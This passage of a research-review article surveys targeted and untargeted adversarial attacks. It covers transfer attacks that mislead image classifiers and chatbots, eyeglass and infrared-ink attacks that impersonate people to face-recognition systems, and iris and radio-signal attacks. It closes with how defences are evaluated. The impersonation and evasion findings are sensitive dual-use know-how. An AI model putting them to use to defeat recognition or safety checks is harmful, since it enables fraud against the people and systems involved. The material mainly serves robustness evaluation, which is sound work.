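| MobileNet | 96% | 80% | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| ShuffleNet | 85% | 64% | 81% | 21% | 84% |
| RepVGG | 95% | 72% | 89% | 26% | 90% |
| ViT | 97% | 98% | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| Swin | 96% | 96% | 93% | 87% | 95% |

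The researchers' explanation, that some classes depend on colours and other broad features, fits the first five networks but not the last two. The first five are convolutional, meaning that they process a picture by building up from small patches, and the last two are transformers. "Road" was easy to produce on both transformers, and on ViT it was easier than "motorcycle", so the difficulty can't depend on the class alone.

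At least two things could explain the difference. The version of CLIP used to build the noise is a vision transformer, like ViT and Swin, so its features may be closer to theirs. The researchers also briefly fine-tuned pre-trained versions of ViT and Swin on CIFAR-100, whereas they downloaded the other networks ready-made. The study doesn't separate these causes.

On ImageNet, "Labrador retriever" was the hardest of five targets, with an average success rate of 23%, compared with 70% for "hen". But the noise put "Labrador retriever" among the model's top five labels 63% of the time, so the target often came close to first place while another class stayed ahead. Those other classes may have been other dog breeds. If so, this is the class-in-between problem again, and copying colours better wouldn't necessarily solve it.

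The success of a targeted attack also depends on the picture's original class. In Inkawhich and colleagues' test, attacks aimed at "snake" succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures and 32% of clothing pictures. Attacks aimed at "beetle" succeeded most often on terriers, at 51%, and least often on fungi, at 16%. The best starting class changed with the target, so an attacker can't rely on one kind of picture for every target. An attacker who is free to choose the picture can still improve the odds a good deal by picking one that suits the target.

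The CLIP study also tested its "hen" pattern, limited to 16 brightness levels, on three chatbots that have since been superseded. The researchers sent each chatbot 100 altered photographs and asked it what they showed.

| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| Both the target and the original object | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the target recognised as an overlay | 0% | 10% | 24% |
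| Some other object | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Only the original object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

The study counts the first two rows as successes, which gives rates of 80%, 64% and 54%. The stricter rule for a classifier would count only the first row, which would lower the success rate on GPT-4o from 54% to 16%.

### How much of the gap came from weak methods

Much of the early gap in transfer came from the attacks themselves. Inkawhich and colleagues compared two methods on 20 targets, using the same pictures and the same limit, with surrogates trained on ImageNet and attacked models trained to recognise places. The older method, which works on the surrogate's output, caused an error on 58% of pictures on average and produced the chosen label on 2.6%. The newer method, which works on internal features, raised these figures to 86% and 33%, making errors about 1.5 times as common and chosen labels about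 13 times as common.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the best untargeted method averaged a 96% success rate and the best targeted method 78%, so a chosen label was only about a fifth less likely than an error. The true gap is probably wider. The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for only 10. On one network, L2T reached its target more often (94%) than its untargeted version caused any error (88%), so the shorter run must have missed some possible errors. The untargeted rates are also close to the 100% maximum. On ViT, the hardest of the seven networks to attack, the best rates were 91% for any error and 42% for a chosen label, so an error was more than twice as likely. And only L2T reached the 78% average, since no other targeted method in the table exceeded 54%.

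A smaller limit on the change would probably widen the gap again. When the CLIP study halved its limit from 32 to 16 brightness levels, its method's average targeted success on ImageNet fell from 70% to 30%. Success fell from 65% to 17% for FFT, a rival method, and from 28% to 5% for the logit attack. The study didn't run untargeted attacks at both limits, so it can't show how much less their success would have fallen.

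Better methods have raised targeted success rates more than they have reduced the extra queries that targeted attacks need. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, the best targeted attack succeeds 58% of the time, nearly four times as often as the weakest. But even the best attacks need several times as many queries to reach a chosen class as to cause any error.

A surrogate can reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Inkawhich and colleagues ran a query attack toward one of their target classes, "mustelid" (the weasel family), with and without a starting change made on surrogates. Without it, the attack's success rate was 12% after 500 queries and 30% after 1,000. With it, the rate was 24% before the first query, 61% after 500 and 81% after 1,000. The CLIP study similarly started a label-only attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from its noise pattern. This cut the average number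 of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the pictures needed no more than 12.

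## Trials on face, eye and radio recognition

Studies of recognition systems test attacks on tasks where errors have practical consequences, often with dozens or hundreds of classes and sometimes through real cameras and radios. But many involve only a few volunteers or selected pairs, and several tested attacks on models that are now old. Face-recognition researchers call untargeted attacks dodging and targeted attacks impersonation.

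### Eyeglasses in front of a camera

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked three networks that recognised 10, 143 and 2,622 people. They knew the networks' parameters and changed only the pixels of eyeglass frames in stored photographs. Every dodging attempt succeeded on all three networks, and every impersonation attempt succeeded on the two smaller ones. On the largest, 55 of 60 impersonation attempts succeeded (about 92%).

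Sharif and colleagues suggest that with so many people in the system, other identities lie between some attackers and their targets. Five failures are too few to test this explanation. An attack that could change the whole face always succeeded, even with 2,622 people in the system, so the failures probably occurred because the attack could change only the glasses.

Three of the researchers then wore printed versions of the frames in front of a camera. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence also passed a threshold chosen to keep out ordinary impostors.

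| People in the system | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | B | 97% | Wearer C | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | C | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

On average, dodging succeeded 96% of the time and impersonation 68%, or 54% with the threshold. A threshold doesn't make dodging harder, because an attacker whose face is rejected has also avoided being recognised.

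Impersonation success varied far more between pairs than dodging success did between wearers. Resemblance doesn't explain the pattern well, since wearer A, a man, was usually classified as Jovovich, while wearer C, also a man, was seldom classified as Owen. Each percentage comes from 30 to 50 photographs of one person in one session, so it describes that pair fairly well but is weak evidence about others.

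Wearer C's first pair of frames never fooled the ten-person network, but a larger pair did. C was the only one of the three wearers who had glasses on in the training photographs, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with C. If they are right, a person can be a hard starting class because of an accident in the training data.

The researchers also attacked Face++, a commercial service, after training it on the same ten people. Randomly coloured glasses were enough for dodging on several photographs. Impersonation required a search, and the average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134 across four pairs of attacker and target. All of these attacks succeeded, but only on stored images.

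### Infrared cameras and larger groups

Some access-control systems use near-infrared cameras, which also work in the dark. In *Accessorize in the Dark* (2023), Cohen and Sharif tested glasses worn to fool such systems and reported average success rates of 98% for dodging and 78% for impersonation. They found that impersonation required, crucially, making the wearer's face less similar to everyone who resembled it more than the target did, or nearly as much. This supports the idea that other identities make impersonation harder.

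Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, compared the glasses with patches of transparent ink that absorbs infrared light. They used photograph collections of 725, 150 and 80 people and attacked four networks. These are averages over the networks, for attacks on stored images:

| Attack | People in the collection | Dodging | Impersonation |
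|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, model known | 725 | 89% | 23% |
| | 150 | 94% | 93% |
| | 80 | 89% | 86% |
| Glasses, transferred from another model | 725 | 39% | 5% |
| | 150 | 31% | 22% |
| | 80 | 43% | 30% |
| Ink, using only the model's labels and scores | 725 | 84% | 53% |
| | 150 | 71% | 39% |
| | 80 | 83% | 63% |

When the attacker knew the model, the glasses worked almost as well for impersonation as for dodging with 80 or 150 people, but far less well with 725. We would expect this if extra identities make it harder to reach a target. The ink results don't fit that pattern, because impersonation was least successful with 150 people. With 725 people, the ink attack also reached its targets more than twice as often as the glasses, despite using less information, so many of the targets that the glasses missed must have been reachable by other means. The collections differ in lighting and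 facial expression as well as size, so a better test would vary the number of enrolled people within one collection.

(The paper's text gives the ink attack's average for dodging as 65%. That is the average over both aims in its own table. The average for dodging alone is 79%.)

In video of volunteers wearing the ink, the attack succeeded in 82% of frames, but Xie and colleagues don't give separate figures for hiding the wearer's identity and impersonating a chosen person. Ink in random places fooled the networks in about 46% of frames, and one network in 91%. Random marks can easily hide who someone is, but they would rarely produce one chosen name out of hundreds. When volunteers wore the ink to impersonate someone, Xie and colleagues report only that the network's confidence score for the wearer's true identity fell, which doesn't show that it identified the wearer as the target.

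Tests on stored images are a limited guide to live recognition. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises in real life and concluded that digital attacks work well but don't capture the complexity of live systems.

### Ninety pairs of public figures

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked general AI models that answer questions about pictures, not dedicated face-recognition systems. They took one photograph of each of ten public figures and altered it in nine ways, each meant to make a model name a different one of the other nine people. They changed no pixel value by more than 8 brightness levels. They used public image models to compute the changes, then asked four other models who was in the picture.

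| Model | Didn't name the real person | Named the target |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 96% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 88% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 22% |

The attacks hid the real person about 1.8 to 3.8 times as often as they produced the chosen name. The first column also counts answers that name nobody, which would avoid recognition but aren't wrong names. Every picture was aimed at a particular person, so an attack designed only to hide someone might have succeeded more often. With a limit of 4 brightness levels instead of 8, the models almost never named the target.

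Success also depended on the pairing of starting person and target. Men were easier targets than women whatever the starting person's gender, and attacks from a man to a woman succeeded least often, at 23% on average. Attacks between white figures, and between South Asian figures, succeeded 62% of the time, while no pairing of groups that involved Black figures exceeded 29%. Zhang and colleagues caution that these groups contained only two or three people, and that pose, facial angle and image composition could also explain the differences.

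### When a face matches two people

If a system accepts two faces as the same person whenever the distance between them is below a threshold, an attacker can impersonate someone else and still be recognized as themselves. For example, if the threshold is 1.0, an altered face at a distance of 0.9 from the target and 0.8 from the attacker matches both.

In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) transferred altered faces to a model the attacker hadn't seen. Most of the faces that matched the target still matched the attacker too. The rule that an untargeted attack never needs a larger change than a targeted one therefore fails for face recognition systems. Tools that protect privacy by making a face resemble someone else's have the same problem. According to *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion*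 (2025), they give only weak protection against recognition of the real person.

*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) tests a patch meant to make one person pass as another. On one face network, the patch raised average similarity to the target from 18% to 48%, but similarity to the original person was still 69%. The attack counted as a success whenever similarity to the target passed a threshold, which happened 27% of the time on this network and 54% on another. A separate dodging attack cut the average precision of a search for the same pedestrian across cameras from 90% to 0.4%. The two attacks were tested on different pictures with different measures, so these figures don't show how much harder impersonation was.

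### Matching another person's eye

A typical eye recognition system turns a picture of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, into a string of bits and compares two strings by the share of bits that differ. In *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*, Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019) attacked a system of this kind with 3,040 images of 231 people. Two images matched if fewer than 32% of the bits differed.

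The strings for two different eyes typically differ in about half of their bits. An attacker who wants to avoid recognition has to change about a third of the bits, but can choose any of them. Matching a chosen person can take fewer changes, but they must be to bits on which the two eyes differ. Many bits are also correlated, so changing the picture to correct one bit may make another wrong.

The table shows success rates when each iteration could change a pixel by up to 0.0005 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale. The iteration limit therefore also limits the total change.

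| Iteration limit | Largest possible change to a pixel | Avoided recognition | Matched the chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.025 | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| 300 | 0.15 | 99.6% | 97.6% |

In Soleymani and colleagues' results, the success rate drops moderately when the attacker has to match a particular person, though they write that it "drops drastically". At 100 iterations, the largest gap between untargeted and targeted attacks for any step size they tried was about 17 percentage points. With steps of 0.002 or more, both attacks always succeeded within 100 iterations.

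The gap in distortion is wider. With the smallest steps, matching a chosen person took 2.7 times as much change as avoiding recognition. The ratio rose to 5 when the system compared only 1,024 bits and the attacker knew which ones. Knowing the bits more than halved the change needed to avoid recognition but reduced the change needed to match a chosen person by only 18%.

These ratios probably overstate how much more change a targeted attack needs. The targeted attack continued until only 25% of the bits differed, although a 32% difference was enough for a match. The study also divided the targeted change by the number of pixels usable in both eyes, which can't be larger than the number usable in one eye.

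A match in this system depends only on the two eyes being compared, so the attacker doesn't have to make the target a better match than the other people enrolled. Enrolling more people wouldn't make a chosen person harder to match. The researchers altered stored images, so the results don't show whether the attack would work on an eye in front of a scanner.

### Twenty-four types of radio signal

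Radio transmitters encode data by varying a wave's amplitude, frequency or phase, and each way of doing this is called a modulation type. Some jamming and interception systems identify a signal's modulation type before they act. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, attacked a network that distinguishes 24 types. A sender who wants to avoid jamming may only need the network to misidentify the type, while one who wants a signal to pass for a specific other type needs the network to choose that type.

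For a source type s and a target type t, they define targeted success as

A(s, t) = (altered signals of type s that the network labels t) / (all signals of type s).

This gives a table of 552 source-target pairs. The formula includes signals that the network already labelled t, and the network was only 82.5% accurate even with little noise, so some pairs would have scored above zero without any attack.

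Sandler and colleagues compared three kinds of perturbation: one computed for each signal, one made for each source type, and one used for all signals. All three caused many errors in untargeted attacks. At small budgets, the perturbations made for each source type did better than those computed for each signal, so the search for individual perturbations must have missed some changes that would have worked.

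In targeted attacks, perturbations computed for each signal were far more effective than either kind of reusable perturbation. Even with perturbations computed for each signal, some modulation types were much easier to start from or to reach than others, as in the digit-pair tables. The reusable perturbations pushed signals toward a few labels whatever the target, mainly AM-DSB-SC, a form of amplitude modulation, and to a lesser extent 128 QAM, which varies both amplitude and phase. The paper shows the results for each pair only in a chart, so exact rates aren't available.

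In an extreme case, a perturbation that made the classifier label every signal AM-DSB-SC would cause an error on all signals of the other 23 types. But for each of those types, it would reach only one of the 23 possible targets, so its average targeted success rate would be about 4%.

Reusable perturbations don't always favour a few labels. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reports that, across ten randomly chosen target classes, such perturbations steered predictions on photographs to the target 67% of the time on average. The radio result may therefore reflect the network or the attack method, and the radio study doesn't separate the two.

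Reusable perturbations are weak, which is a practical obstacle for radio because computing a new one for each signal takes too long for live transmission. Sandler and colleagues found no fast substitute for targeted attacks. They broadcast perturbed signals between two radios 4 to 16 feet apart, and the attack remained almost as effective over that range. But they measured only the drop in the network's accuracy, so the trial doesn't show whether an attacker could produce a chosen label over the air. The more recent *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) also uses only an untargeted attack.

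## What targeted attacks show about defended models

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking the defended model and reporting its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still labels correctly. A defence tested only with targeted attacks on randomly chosen classes looks stronger than it is, because most of those classes are hard to reach. But targeted attacks often fool the model on more inputs than an untargeted attack does if the evaluator tries several targets in turn and counts any error as a success.

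### Tests with random targets

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a form of adversarial training that also penalises a network for giving different logits to a clean image and its attacked version. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels, they reported a white-box accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for their adversarial training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Every attack they tested targeted either a random class or the least likely one, and used at most 10 steps. Kannan and colleagues left out untargeted attacks because these may only change the prediction from one dog breed to a similar one, and cited published advice by Athalye and two co-authors.

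Athalye disagreed with this use of the advice. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) argue in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that the advice was about how to evaluate attacks, not how to show that a defence is secure. They attacked the defenders' released model with the same limit but up to 1,000 steps.

| Test | Accuracy under attack | Target label produced |
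|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues, random and least likely targets | 27.9% | not reported |
| Engstrom and colleagues, random targets | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, no target | 0.1% | – |

The defenders accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. An attack on random targets broke the released model almost completely, so the use of random targets was not what had hidden its weakness. The number of steps mattered more, since raising it from 20 to 100 in the defenders' own test code was enough to lower the accuracy significantly.

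In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) tested three defended networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels. One of the defences, local linearity, penalises a network if its loss near a training image departs from a straight-line prediction.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Random target produced |
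|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Local linearity | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

The targeted attacks produced a randomly chosen class on only 4 or 5 of the 1,000 pictures, while the untargeted attack fooled the networks on 35% to 44% of the pictures they had labelled correctly. Both results are possible because ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each picture. A 0.5% success rate means the attack could reach about five of them on an average picture, and an untargeted attacker needs only one. Testing with random targets also hid differences between the defences. Their results differed by a single picture, but under the untargeted attack local linearity kept 7 to 8 percentage points more accuracy than the others.

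Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to run both targeted and untargeted attacks and to state which kind produced each result. They note that an untargeted attack is easier in theory, but that in practice targeting each wrong class in turn can give better results than a single untargeted run.

### Why several targets find more errors

A common untargeted attack tries to raise the highest-scoring wrong class above the true one, so its direction depends on which wrong class scores highest at the starting point. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can fail, using an example much like the following. The input has one feature, x, which starts at 0 and may change by at most 1. The true class is A, and the scores are A = 0, B = x − 1.2 and C = −1.4x − 1.2.

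| x | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −2.6 |

Only C can outscore A, and only near the left end. Attacks often start from a random point within the budget. If that point is to the right of 0, B is the leading wrong class, so an untargeted attack moves right and gets stuck at x = 1, where A still has the highest score. With two random starts, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. With one run aimed at B and one aimed at C, the run aimed at C always succeeds.

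In Gowal and colleagues' multi-targeted attack, each run raises the score of one wrong class relative to the true class, and any wrong label counts as a success. They prove that for a linear classifier with an ordinary limit on the size of the change, one run per wrong class always finds the best possible attack, because the difference between two linear scores has only one peak. The untargeted loss can have several. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, two untargeted runs found an error 96.2% of the time when one existed, and 92.4% of the time when only one wrong class was within reach. Well-defended models leave few wrong classes within reach, so an untargeted attack on them is most likely to move toward a class it can't reach.

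An attacker who needs one particular label has a harder goal than one who accepts any error. An evaluator who searches over target classes also accepts any error, and uses each target only to direct the search. If a run aimed at class C ends in another wrong class, B, the evaluator can count it as a success even though it would not satisfy an attacker who needed C.

With equal computation, the multi-targeted attack reduced the accuracy of two defended CIFAR-10 networks to 44.1% and 53.1%, compared with 44.5% and 53.7% under the untargeted attack. On a defended MNIST network, the untargeted attack did slightly better, leaving 88.2% accuracy compared with 88.4%. Gowal and colleagues found that this network's scores bend more sharply near the images, so extra random starts help more than extra targets.

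When Qin and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 using the same network design, the choice of attack changed which defence looked best. One of the methods, TRADES, balances accuracy against robustness.

| Training method | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Accuracy, multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| Local linearity | 55.0% | 52.8% |
| TRADES | 51.7% | 50.5% |

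Adversarial training falls from first place to last. A defence from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), which adds denoising blocks to a network and uses random targets in both training and testing, also lost its lead. Gowal and colleagues found that it beat an ordinary adversarially trained network under untargeted attacks but only matched it under the multi-targeted attack.

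### AutoAttack and flat gradients

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, included a search over target classes in AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two of the attacks target each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. The others are an untargeted gradient attack and a black-box attack that tries random changes. An input counts as broken if any of the four causes an error. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the defenders had reported for 48 of 49 defended networks, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them.

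Croce and Hein also compared targeted and untargeted versions of their main gradient attack. Outside MNIST, the targeted version lowered accuracy further on 35 of 36 networks, typically by about 2.5 percentage points and by as much as 12.5. On MNIST it usually did slightly worse. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted version, which had nine runs per input while the untargeted one had five.

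Some of the benefit credited to targeted attacks can come from a better loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, an untargeted attack with cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.7% because the gradient was zero almost everywhere. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes neither the predicted labels nor this ratio, so a model's high confidence no longer makes the gradient vanish. With the new loss, the untargeted attack left accuracy at 44.5%, and targeting nine classes lowered it only to 41.2%.

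Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace the flat gradients to rounding. If the true class leads by 20 logits, a rival's probability is about 0.000000002, which is too small to register beside a probability of nearly 1 in the usual 32-bit format. They analyse four cases, in which the useful part of the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to different quantities:

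| Attack | Before it succeeds | After it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1 − highest probability | highest probability |
| Targeted | highest probability − target's probability | 1 − highest probability |

When a model is very confident in its prediction, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes very small for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted one, so the targeted attack still has a clear direction to follow.

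Yu and colleagues rescale the logits at every step to minimize the damage from rounding. On one of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks, 100 steps with this loss reduced accuracy to 65.95%, compared with 65.87% for AutoAttack, which uses at least 4,900 steps. But rescaling doesn't always replace a search over targets. On a network trained with a method called MMA, the rescaled loss reduced accuracy to 47.1%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.8%. Croce and Hein had found a similar gap on another MMA network, where accuracy was 50.3% under the untargeted version of their attack and 41.7% under the targeted version.

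### Choosing which targets to try

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet. AutoAttack chooses the classes with the highest scores, which aren't always the nearest. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) instead ranks the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes by estimated distance and attacks the first nine. It uses DeepFool's linear distance formula but calculates it only once, at the original image, instead of at every step. The ranking stays useful if the network is nearly linear over the short distance to an error, and measurements on two defended networks roughly support that near-linearity. In two of the examples where MALT succeeded and AutoAttack failed, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

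On five defended ImageNet networks, MALT reduced accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, or one to three images out of 5,000. On four CIFAR-100 networks, the difference was 0 to 0.07 points. MALT also succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did. It ran about 5 times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100.

MALT is faster than AutoAttack mostly because it runs one attack instead of four. Melamed and colleagues count at most 1,900 passes through the network per image for MALT and 9,727 for AutoAttack, but only 1,800 of AutoAttack's passes come from its nine-target gradient attack. MALT's better ranking of target classes made the other three attacks unnecessary on these nine networks, though they may still be needed against an unfamiliar defence. On one CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tests, the nine-target gradient attack reduced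 accuracy to 32.3%, while the black-box attack reduced it to 20.4%.

Yu and colleagues describe AutoAttack, which includes targeted attacks, as the de facto standard for measuring robustness. Many current figures for robustness to "any error" therefore rest partly on targeted runs. Those figures don't measure how hard it is to produce a chosen label, because AutoAttack doesn't count how often a targeted run ends in its target class.

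### Defences that weigh errors by pair

Robust accuracy treats all errors alike, but defenders often don't. Carlini and colleagues note that a malware defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A cost matrix can express such priorities by giving the harm done when an input from one class receives the label of another. These costs for road signs are invented:

| True sign | Labelled "stop" | Labelled "give way" | Labelled "speed limit" |
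|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Give way | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Speed limit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose misclassifying a stop sign as "give way" carries a penalty of 1, and misclassifying it as "speed limit" carries a penalty of 10. The worst penalty for a picture of a stop sign is then 1 if an attacker can cause only the first error, and 10 if the attacker can cause both. Averaging the worst penalty over all test pictures gives a cost-sensitive measure of robustness. Ordinary robust accuracy would count the picture as a failure in either case.

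Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget can cause an error on a given input. To rule out label t for an input of class y, it is enough to prove that

f_y(x') − f_t(x') > 0 for every allowed x',

where f_y and f_t are the two classes' scores. An ordinary certificate needs this proof for every wrong class. A cost-sensitive one needs it only for the errors that have a cost, so training can concentrate on those. Zhang and Evans proposed this approach in 2019, adapting an existing method for training certifiable networks. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they substantially reduced the cost-sensitive error while maintaining ordinary accuracy.

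Such a guarantee can be misleading without the accuracy on each class. A model that never predicts "speed limit" is protected against false speed limits, but it mislabels every real one. Protecting against larger changes can also lower overall accuracy. Qin and colleagues' local linearity method gave 72.7% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures when they trained for changes of 4 brightness levels, but only 51.2% when they trained for 16.

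### Checking reported results

An untargeted attack should succeed at least as often as an attack on any single target, given the same inputs and budget. If it doesn't, the untargeted search missed errors, as the one-step attack on the Iris flowers did. The evaluator can fix the untargeted count by including every error found in the targeted runs. Carlini and colleagues likewise recommend that evaluators using any set of attacks take the strongest result for each input rather than the average for each attack.

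The least likely class should usually be among the hardest targets, with exceptions because the distance to a class also depends on how fast its score rises as the input changes. If the least likely class is generally as easy to reach as the runner-up, the perturbation budget may be so large that almost any attack works, or the success rate may include inputs that already had the target label.

If every target is a wrong label, accuracy under a targeted attack and the attack's success rate can't add up to more than 100%. For the logit-pairing model, accuracy was 0.6% and the success rate was 98.6%, so about 0.8% of the pictures were assigned to some third class. A paper has to report both figures to show how the errors split between the target and other wrong classes.

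Doubling the number of steps shouldn't noticeably raise the success rate. If it does, the attack stopped too early, which is how the released logit-pairing model could look robust at first. A larger perturbation budget should never lower the success rate. Once every pixel can change by half of the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing. An attack that uses the model's parameters should succeed more often than a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs. If the black-box attack succeeds more often, the defence has probably hidden the useful gradients without removing the errors.
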